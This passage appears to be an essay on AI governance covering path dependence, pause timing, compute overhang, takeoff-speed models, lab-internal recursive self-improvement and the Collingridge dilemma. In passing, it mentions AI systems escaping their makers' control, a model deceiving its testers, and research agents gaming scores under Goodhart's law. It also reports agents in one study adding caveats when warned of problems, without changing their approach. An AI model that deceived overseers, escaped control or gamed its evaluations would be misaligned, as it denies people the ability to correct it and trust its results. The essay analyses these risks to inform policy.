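An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events, including minor ones, as well as on the merits of the options. The standard railway gauge is an example. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, opened in 1830, with rails about 4 feet 8½ inches apart, close to the gauge of the colliery lines he knew. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose 7 feet for the Great Western Railway, and his trains were faster. But most British track used Stephenson's gauge, and a new line was worth more if trains could run onto it from neighbouring lines. The Great Western converted its last broad-gauge track in 1892. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) finds that chance events and this kind of feedback also determined the gauges of continental Europe, North America and Australia.

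The economist Brian Arthur modelled the process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. In a simple version, customers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B, with half preferring each. Customers value their favourite at 10 and the other at 7, and add 1 to either technology's value for every earlier customer who chose it. While the two are roughly level, everyone picks their favourite. Once B is more than three customers ahead, even people who prefer A choose B, and A never gains another customer. A chance run of early arrivals can therefore decide which technology wins. A subsidy of just over 1 would win back the people who prefer A when B is four customers ahead, but it would have to exceed 97 when B is 100 ahead.

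Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck with the worse technology, since anyone who could profit from a better one has a reason to pay for the switch. But if AI can get locked in like this, its form will be much easier to influence early on.

People can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Drago recommends a strategy for doing this, called differential technological development, which can include slowing down dangerous technologies as well as speeding up safer ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, credit the idea to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Suppose a program that can design dangerous viruses would arrive in 2030, and air filters that stop most infections in 2033. If the chance of a disaster is 5% in each year between, the chance over the three-year gap is about 14%. Delaying the program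 by a year and bringing the filters forward by two would remove the gap. The world would still end up with both technologies, so the strategy is compatible with Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability.

It is harder to apply to AI because the same research can belong in both categories. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also easier to sell, and the revenue pays for the next model.

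### Assisting workers or replacing them

Some economists think people can also direct innovation towards assisting workers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish technologies that make labour more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, narrow the gap between novices and experts, or create new tasks. Only new tasks are sure to benefit workers, because they create demand for new human skills. Technology that assists some workers can hurt others. Satellite navigation, for example, lets a newcomer find the way around London almost as well as a taxi driver who spent years memorising the streets, which makes the driver's knowledge less valuable.

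Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies may invest too little in AI that benefits workers, because of poor incentives, path dependence and an ideology that favours automation. Their remedies include investment in health care and education, tax reform, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise. The economist Joshua Gans objects in *WTF is pro worker AI* that he can't tell what pro-worker AI is, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants to tax or subsidise it. The same model can help a lawyer draft contracts or let a firm do without a junior lawyer, so officials would have to judge how each company uses it.

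Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, give more specific criteria: how well an innovation complements labour, how much labour goes into the goods it affects, and how well paid the affected workers are. They name intelligent assistants that make people more productive as an example of an innovation that helps workers.

The founders of Mechanize expect full automation to replace AI assistance eventually because it is more profitable. Suppose an employee with an AI assistant produces goods worth 120 and costs 60 in wages and 10 for the assistant, leaving a profit of 50. A machine working alone produces 90 and costs 50, leaving 40, so the employer keeps the employee. If the machine's cost falls to 20, the profit from using it rises to 70 and the employer switches. A tax of 25 on the machine would reduce that profit to 45, and the employer would keep the employee.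 But if the machine improves enough to produce 120, the profit before tax is 100, and the tax would have to exceed 50 to keep the employee in work. By then the employee adds nothing to output, so the tax only preserves unnecessary work.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a later version of *Steering Technological Progress*. As technology makes labour less valuable, steering that technology becomes more worthwhile at first, but beyond a certain point governments do better to redistribute income. Steering also does more good where social safety nets work badly. So Mechanize could be right about the end point while society still has important choices about the years before it and about who receives the income when machines do the work.

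### When a delay has lasting effects

A two-year delay is over in two years. It has lasting effects only if people use it to do something that endures and that they wouldn't otherwise have done. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, provide a way to measure this. They take some feature of the world, such as a law, and ask how much of its value comes from a particular event. If the event adds ΔV to the feature's total value and ΔT to its duration, which then comes to T, they define:

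- Significance is ΔV/ΔT, the average value per year of the extra time.
- Persistence is T, how long the feature lasts.
- Contingency is ΔT/T, the share of that time that depends on the event.

Multiplying the three gives ΔV.

Suppose legislators use a two-year delay to pass a law on outside testing of AI, and the law produces 1 unit of benefit a year for 50 years. If they would have passed the same law two years later without the delay, its contingency is 2/50, or 4%, and the delay adds 1 × 50 × 0.04 = 2 units. If AI companies would have become too powerful to regulate by then, the contingency is 100% and the delay adds 50 units. Nobody could tell which case applied by reading the law.

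The framework also works with probabilities. If a delay raises the chance that people keep control of AI from 60% to 80%, the expected time in control rises by a third. A quarter of the new total (0.2/0.8) depends on the delay. If that control would last for centuries, even a short delay could be extremely valuable.

### A year of research and a year of waiting

Amodei's case for gaining a year or two assumes that researchers would use the time to improve those odds. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this with a hazard rate, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of control:

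λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S)

F is AI's capability and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. The first term, h, is the danger of operating the current model and grows with the time people spend using it. The second, k, is the danger of each step to a stronger model. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Gan starts with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan adds a one-year pause at the start, during which safety researchers continue at their usual rate and each month of work removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The last column below applies his formula to a pause in which nobody learns anything.

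| | No pause | A year of safety research | A year of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard during the pause | 0 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| Hazard afterwards | 1.386 | 0.493 | 1.386 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 40% | 76% |

The wasted year makes things slightly worse, because people keep using the existing model and face the same dangers afterwards. But the 40% in the middle column is the AI Futures Project's judgement about a regime of safety checks, and Gan chose the 8.3% to match it. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. If that research were half as productive and the risk without a pause were still 75%, the same year would reduce the risk only to 57%.

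A developer could also put all its computing power into safety during the pause. In the scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so after a year's delay the developer can repeat its original research programme with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it uses the rest for safety too, Gan finds that the risk falls to 8%, even if research is only 69% as productive as he first assumed. Customers would get nothing for two and a half years, which would be hard for a company that depends on their money.

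Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes the cost of waiting in lives. He considers only people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left, and supposes that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. The best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the initial risk of extinction, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

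| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research achieves nothing, launching is the better choice in this model even at an 80% risk of extinction, because everyone alive will otherwise die of something else. That result depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. In a simpler choice between launching now and never, Bostrom would accept a risk of up to 97%, but only 33% if superintelligence added 20 years to people's lives. He also leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström replied to the paper in *Full speed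 ahead*, calling accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom, however, favours moving quickly only until developers have a system powerful enough to be dangerous, then pausing before wide deployment. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after that point, because developers can then study the system itself. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and then 25% a year for another year, so a pause of 1.3 years cuts a 50% risk to about 26%.

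A late pause is much more dangerous if people are already using the system. By the end of Gan's scenario, just operating the strongest model carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month, so a month of waiting would carry a 45% chance of catastrophe even if no research took place. Bostrom's late pause makes sense only if developers keep the system under tight control while they study it.

### Whether a delay leads to a jump

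Critics of pauses object that while AI developers wait, manufacturers keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use all of these gains at once, and AI advances suddenly. People in the field call the unused potential an overhang. If the available computing power doubles every six months, for example, developers will have 16 times as much after two years. A sudden jump would give researchers and governments less time to learn from each generation of models than steady progress would.

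According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a jump can happen only if the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way around it. Progress must also be able to catch up with where it would have been, instead of resuming at its old pace. A government can make a sudden end less likely by raising the limit in steps or replacing it with safety tests.

Catching up is hard because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one. Chips might also improve more slowly during a pause, since AI is one of their main markets. If computing power doubled only once a year, developers would have 4 times as much after two years instead of 16 times as much.

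The evidence is mixed on whether limiting computing power would also slow progress in algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits would dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms, so improvements would still accumulate under a looser limit. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many improvements help mainly in very large models, so limiting computing power may slow algorithmic progress as well. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects that slower growth in computing power would delay AI that can do month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. This forecast assumes that AI doesn't set off runaway progress through better software alone, which is less safe to assume now that AI does much of the work of building AI.

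AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress and finds no good example of overhang. The closest is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and hardly resumed until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend. Engines had kept improving during the pause because aircraft needed them, whereas AI developers are among the biggest buyers of the chips they depend on.

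This search is somewhat reassuring, but governments rarely lift a ban completely, so there have been few chances to observe a jump. A jump is most likely after a short pause that limits only large training runs, doesn't restrict chip-making or research on algorithms, and ends everywhere on a fixed date. Even if AI then caught up completely, it would be no more advanced than it would have been without the pause, and people would keep any safety knowledge they had gained.

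As computing power accumulates during a joint pause, rivals also become more tempted to cheat. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a trailing country that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If both countries kept to the agreement for two years first, it would need less than six, because it would have far more computing power by then. The other side would therefore have less than half as long to notice the breach and respond.

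### Driverless cars and laboratories

Governments can control how people use a technology even if they can't prevent its invention. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. To return, the company must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. It can still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

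The department could act within a week because Waymo already needed a permit, so officials only had to add a restriction to it. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) notes that the department's authority ends at the state line, but Waymo also took its cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after similar incidents, but its corrections hadn't solved the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban may make the roads less safe, since Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Still, a public authority saw a problem and changed what happened on the roads.

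This kind of control is harder to apply to AI that a frontier developer uses in its own laboratory. Other drivers can film a car on a freeway, but outsiders can't see which model a company's researchers are using. Gan lists what regulators would need to observe to enforce various limits. One proposal would make developers do their research with models at least nine months old, so officials would have to know which model the researchers used. Another would cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, which outside assessors would have to estimate. Both would probably require inspectors with access to the company's computers.

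Even good inspectors would struggle to separate using a model from inventing a new one in a laboratory, because a model that does AI research is helping to build its successor. A ban on selling the model wouldn't stop that. Bostrom favours a pause after developers have a powerful system but before they deploy it widely. The system would still be in the laboratory then, so if the rules covered only public use, a developer could spend the whole pause building something stronger.

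## How fast the transition could be

A developer that kept working in its laboratory during a pause might have a far stronger system within weeks, or only a slightly better one after several years. The speed of progress determines how much anyone outside the company can still do. Governments rarely take less than several months to act on a problem after noticing it. If AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in less time than that, people will have to rely on decisions they have already made.

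### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by their length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would give people time to set up new institutions and correct their mistakes, while in a moderate one they would mostly have to rely on existing institutions. In a fast takeoff, Bostrom writes, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost," so the outcome would depend on earlier preparations.

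People could steer a fast takeoff before it begins, though not after. They could decide how well laboratories guard their models, how thoroughly developers test them, and whether a company may let AI run research unsupervised. But they would have to decide without having seen the danger, which is an extreme form of the Collingridge dilemma.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it absurd that AI could go from clearly below human ability to clearly above it in hours or days, because science and engineering don't move that fast. This argument is convincing for improvements that require training a new large model, which currently takes weeks or months, but less so for improvements that don't, such as better tools for an existing model. Even so, in the best-known recent forecasts, takeoff lasts months or years.

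The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by AI Impacts, defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% recently. So a takeoff that transformed the economy in five years could be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's, and people who say they expect a slow takeoff may mean very different things.

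*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates how little warning Christiano's version might give. It assumes that AI can perfectly replace human workers and that AI's output triples every year. The table shows the results with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
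| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years and then doubles in the fifth, so this takeoff is on the border between slow and fast. It would count as slow if AI's output grew by a factor of 2.9 a year instead of 3. But growth looks ordinary in the first year, and the first unusual figure, 7.1%, comes only two years before the start of the year in which the economy doubles.

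Economic growth may also be the wrong measure to watch. A company could lose control of an AI system, or a government could use one to seize power, before AI had added much to world output. The last chance to change course would have passed while growth still looked normal.

### What happens when AI does the research

Bostrom's explanation of why a takeoff might be fast comes down to one equation, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

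Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the research, this effort grows about as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, every improvement adds to the effort going into the next one.

Economists have a standard model of research that makes this more precise. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of chips, and let R be the research effort. Software then grows at the rate

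g = aR^λ / S^β

where *a* is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, then each time the software doubles, the same researchers make progress at only 71% of their previous rate.

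With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows down. But suppose AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to S and the formula becomes

g = aS^(λ − β)

Software now grows at a rate proportional to its own level raised to the power λ − β. If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up because the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though humans aren't limiting it. Each doubling takes 2^−(λ − β) times as long as the one before. The table covers ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as good, and assumes the first takes six months.

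| λ − β | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

If λ is 0.7, a β of 0.5 gives the first row and a β of 0.9 gives the last. Nobody has measured λ or β accurately enough to know which row is closer to the truth, so people can agree on every visible fact about AI and still disagree about whether ten doublings would take three years or ten.

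Acceleration also makes it worse to respond late. Suppose a government needs a year to act. In the first row, if it starts after the second doubling, the software doubles three more times before its decision takes effect. If it starts after the fifth, the software doubles five more times. In the middle row, the software doubles twice during that year, whenever the government starts.

The totals depend just as much on how long the first doubling takes. If it took one month instead of six, ten doublings would take about 6, 10 or 20 months. Bostrom's fast takeoff would require the first doubling to take days at most. Even if λ − β were 1, so that each doubling took half as long as the last, the total would be 12 months if the first doubling took six.

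The model also puts no limit on how much software can improve. With λ − β at 0.2, infinitely many doublings would take only 46 months in total. Real software must reach some limit before then, but nobody knows whether that limit is three doublings away or thirty. Software that is 1,000 times as efficient can do the same work with a thousandth of the computing power, but that doesn't necessarily make it 1,000 times as intelligent or let it do things that no human can.

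### Forethought's estimates

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, chip technology, or chip production. A single company could run the software loop in its own data centres. Making more chips requires factories, which take years to build and involve suppliers in many countries, so governments would have more chances to notice and intervene. The software loop therefore matters most for whether a takeoff could happen too fast for anyone to respond.

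In another 2025 paper from Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how large a takeoff driven by software alone would be once AI could do all AI research. They put about a 60% chance on more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, happening in less than one year, and about a 20% chance on more than ten. In the first case, a regulator that needed a year to write rules for a new model would finish when the newest models were more than three years of progress ahead of that model.

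These percentages are the researchers' guesses about quantities like λ and β. They leave a large chance, about 40%, that progress is slower. Existing institutions might cope in that case, but few people would want to rely on slower progress.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that such a speed-up would force people to settle many important questions far faster than their institutions were designed to. These include what rights digital beings should have and who should own resources in space. People would have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error, so Forethought recommends preparing in advance. This extends Bostrom's point to slower takeoffs. A year-long takeoff could leave time to switch off a dangerous model, but hardly enough to agree on a new constitutional principle.

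### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The most widely read account of a takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI agents take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and build increasingly intelligent versions of themselves. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. US Vice President JD Vance referred to the scenario in an interview, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction", according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*.

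The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times. It published an improved model on 31 December 2025. HotNews.ro reported that the new forecast puts fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that *AI 2027* placed within a single year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before allowing for any help from AI, they expected it to take longer still, because computing power and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly.

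By November the forecasters had moved in the other direction. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to an estimate by the testing organisation METR, which implied that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This speedup came five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Unless somebody deliberately slows development, all the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, defined as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using AI for research. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

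The forecasters have been open about their errors. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. Their main predicted date moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and back within a year, so they haven't found a reliable way to predict it. The same criticism could apply to anyone who confidently predicts a later date.

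The length of the takeoff matters more than its starting date for whether people can still intervene, and forecasts of the length have varied less. In the original scenario, superintelligence follows full automation of coding within about a year. The early 2026 versions allowed a year and a half to a few years. The November forecast implies a good chance that less than a year will separate a superhuman AI researcher from AI that can do all white-collar work. Every version is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's sense, long enough for an emergency measure but too short for most treaties. Lifland and colleagues don't regard the outcome as fixed. They think the forecast makes it urgent to pause or slow development while that is still possible.

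In November Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that how humanity acts over the next year would greatly affect its future, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave Congress "maybe a year" to act, as Common Dreams reports. The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down.

### Computing power, experiments and data

The feedback model assumes that AI does all the research and that research needs only researchers, neither of which is true yet. If AI makes nine-tenths of a project 100 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, a project that used to take 100 days takes about 11. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't get it below ten. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its engineers now merge so much AI-written code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck.

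People could remove that bottleneck by letting AI review the code, but AI research would still need experiments. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, which takes chips and time no matter how clever the person or program that proposed it. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, as in the accelerating case, but research effort depends partly on computing power. If the supply of chips is fixed and doubling the AI labour multiplies research effort by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, the exponent in the formula falls from 0.2 to 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.5 = −0.08. Growth then slows instead of speeding up, and ten doublings take 78 months instead of 35.

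Better software might loosen this limit by letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips, if they could reliably predict from small experiments what would work in large models. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that many improvements may help mainly in very large models, and testing those takes large training runs. Whether small experiments are enough is one of the main questions in the debate about takeoff speed, and outsiders find it hard to settle because the relevant experiments are trade secrets.

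Data also limits how fast the transition could be. AI can produce its own practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It can't do the same for questions that require real-world observation, such as whether a drug is safe after ten years of use. A takeoff might therefore produce AI that is superhuman at AI research long before it is superhuman at medicine or diplomacy. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't enough to produce superintelligence across all fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Research agents that improve whatever they can score may reach very high scores without gaining much of the ability those scores were meant to measure.

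It is also unclear how much of AI research today's systems can do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of access to one of Anthropic's models, and separate funds for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them two and one out of six.

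The agents failed mostly in their judgement. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards. AI reviewers warned them of many of the problems human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with an OpenAI model and saw nearly all the same failures.

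This is good evidence that AI could not fully replace AI researchers in the summer of 2026, though two papers are a small sample and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. It is weaker evidence about 2027, because stronger models have already appeared. Agents do much better when a computer can score their work. In an experiment by Anthropic, two human researchers spent about a week working on ways to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and recovered 23% of the performance that such supervision normally loses. A team of agents recovered 97% for about $18,000. The agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

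Anthropic responds to doubts about AI's judgement by arguing that AI research rarely advances through flashes of genius. Most progress, it argues, comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. If so, research could still go much faster with people choosing the directions and AI doing everything else. But by Amdahl's law, the time people took to choose would limit the speed-up until AI could do that too. Meanwhile, there would still be people in the laboratory who could notice that something was wrong.

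### Why adoption may be slower than invention

The best-known case against a sudden transition is the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades. Their case doesn't depend on any of the limits above. They restate their reasoning in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, and that many steps separate the two. Because people can intervene at each step, they argue, rapid growth in capabilities is less of a worry.

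Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides set out four steps. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early users learn what to do with it, and finally organisations and laws adapt. When electricity reached factories, many owners replaced their steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and given each machine its own motor. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it.

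There is evidence of the same lag with AI. Nearly a year after OpenAI first released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its free users and 7% of its paying users used them on a given day, according to figures Narayanan cites in an interview with O'Reilly. But such a lag can end quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it added a switch that chose the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything.

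Narayanan and Kapoor think even recursive self-improvement would not make AI's effects arrive quickly. An AI system that redesigned itself would still have to wait for customers, regulators and physical experiments, because a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system. They therefore predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so surprising new capabilities don't refute their prediction.

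Several replies in 2026 accept part of this argument. The journalist Derek Thompson calls the essay one of the wisest pieces he has read about AI, and notes that employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. He also asks what would follow if the essay were wrong and AI that writes its own code set off recursive self-improvement. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but rejects the overall view. A hospital may take ten years to approve a diagnostic program, but that is weak evidence of how fast an AI company can use AI to write code.

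Kapoor and Narayanan responded to Thompson in their newsletter in May. They acknowledged that attackers can use AI to do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it, so their case on safety rests instead on the claims that defenders can use AI too and that societies can make themselves more resilient. They also doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI from spreading, because foreign states can match the best models within months. And they think it isn't particularly hard to keep AI under control, even without first making sure that it shares people's aims.

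The disagreement about safety is less about how fast businesses adopt AI than about whether people can control very capable systems. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can, slow adoption gives society decades to choose how to use AI. If they are wrong, a system could cause a disaster before any customer used it, and slow adoption wouldn't prevent that.

Slow adoption can also make the eventual transition more abrupt, a drawback that supporters of the argument seldom discuss. Suppose that rules and habits keep AI out of most workplaces for five years while laboratories improve it enormously. If those rules and habits then change, society will have to adapt all at once to far more advanced AI, with little experience of weaker systems. Slow adoption preserves a choice only if people use the time to prepare.

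Even the fastest laboratory couldn't speed up everything, though. Anthropic concedes that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election whose date is in the constitution. It expects such bottlenecks to set the pace of change for most people, even if AI research runs as fast as the computers allow. That is more reassuring about factories and hospitals than about elections, since a parliament that meets at its usual intervals would be trying to govern a technology that develops faster than that schedule.

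### Progress inside laboratories

An AI company can adopt its own models for research with almost no delay. It doesn't need a salesperson, a regulator's approval or a customer willing to change, and its engineers can use a model before the public knows it exists. Factory owners took decades to make good use of electricity, while AI's share of Anthropic's new code rose from the low single digits to more than 80% in about 15 months.

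AI could become much more capable without any visible effect on the world. Anthropic notes that how much AI is speeding up AI development can't be measured with public benchmarks and requires evidence from inside the companies. Benchmarks cover the models that testers can access, and companies often use stronger ones internally first. The public learned how good one of Anthropic's unreleased models was at mathematics when the company published the model's proof that VP ≠ VNP. If the model had spent those hours improving its successor instead, the work would have produced nothing to publish.

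Other signs of growth would disappear too. A company that doubled its human research staff would have to advertise jobs and rent offices, and some of the new employees would talk to friends or journalists. A company can add AI researchers by running more copies of a model on chips it already has. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that nearly all of it will be AI.

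An AI laboratory might even take chips away from customers. The public would then notice slower answers, higher prices or a long wait for the next model, and could easily conclude that progress had stalled just as it was speeding up. One would therefore expect slow adoption and average economic growth both if AI is a normal technology and in the early months of a takeoff inside a laboratory.

Suppose a company always releases its software six months after it starts using it. In the accelerating case, with λ − β at 0.2, its internal software is twice as good as the public version at the end of the first doubling. By the end of the tenth, it is eight times as good, because the last three doublings together take only six months. An outsider who said throughout that the company was six months ahead would be right, but would have no way of knowing how much the gap in quality had grown.

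## Warnings that come too late and dependence that grows

A government could easily miss a takeoff inside a laboratory. But people can also lose the chance to intervene when technology advances at an ordinary pace. They may discover the harm only when they already rely on the technology, or they may hand over one decision after another without deciding to give up control.

### The dilemma of control

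The Collingridge dilemma is that people learn a technology's harms only once it is hard to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

They also complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's advice on escaping it. He wanted societies to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose faults people can find quickly and correct cheaply. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long construction times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The largest AI data centres show all four. AI models vary in flexibility. A company can withdraw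 a model within hours if it runs on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded.

CFCs are a nearly pure example of the dilemma. Chemists working for General Motors developed these gases in 1928 to replace the poisonous ones in refrigerators. Nobody had much reason to worry about them until 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. By then manufacturers were using them in aerosols, air conditioners and foam. Governments agreed on a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987, and rich countries had largely stopped making CFCs by 1996, 22 years after the discovery. The gases last so long that scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close only around 2066.

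Collingridge was right that control would be slow, but it wasn't ruinously expensive, because a few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that environmental regulation often lags behind and then catches up. It adds that this counts as success only if nature doesn't collapse suddenly in the meantime. The ozone layer thinned over decades, but people might not have 22 years to respond to an AI system that had escaped its makers' control.

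Biologists acted early in 1974, when they postponed some gene-splicing experiments before anyone knew whether the danger was real. The outcome was good, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests this may have been luck. Experts may have known so little that their risk assessments were closer to a ritual than to a sound basis for continuing.

Public grants gave officials power over those biologists, but private companies pay for most frontier AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also lists AI among technologies that are hard to manage because one name covers so many activities. A rule written for all of them can burden harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. Still, a new technology doesn't always bring a new kind of harm. Public health officials already understand what a known virus would do if AI helped somebody make it. They have much less experience with a model that deceives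 its testers.

### How long a response takes

A response to a problem comes in time only if

detection + decision + enforcement < time remaining

where the time remaining runs from the start of the problem to the point at which people can no longer undo it.

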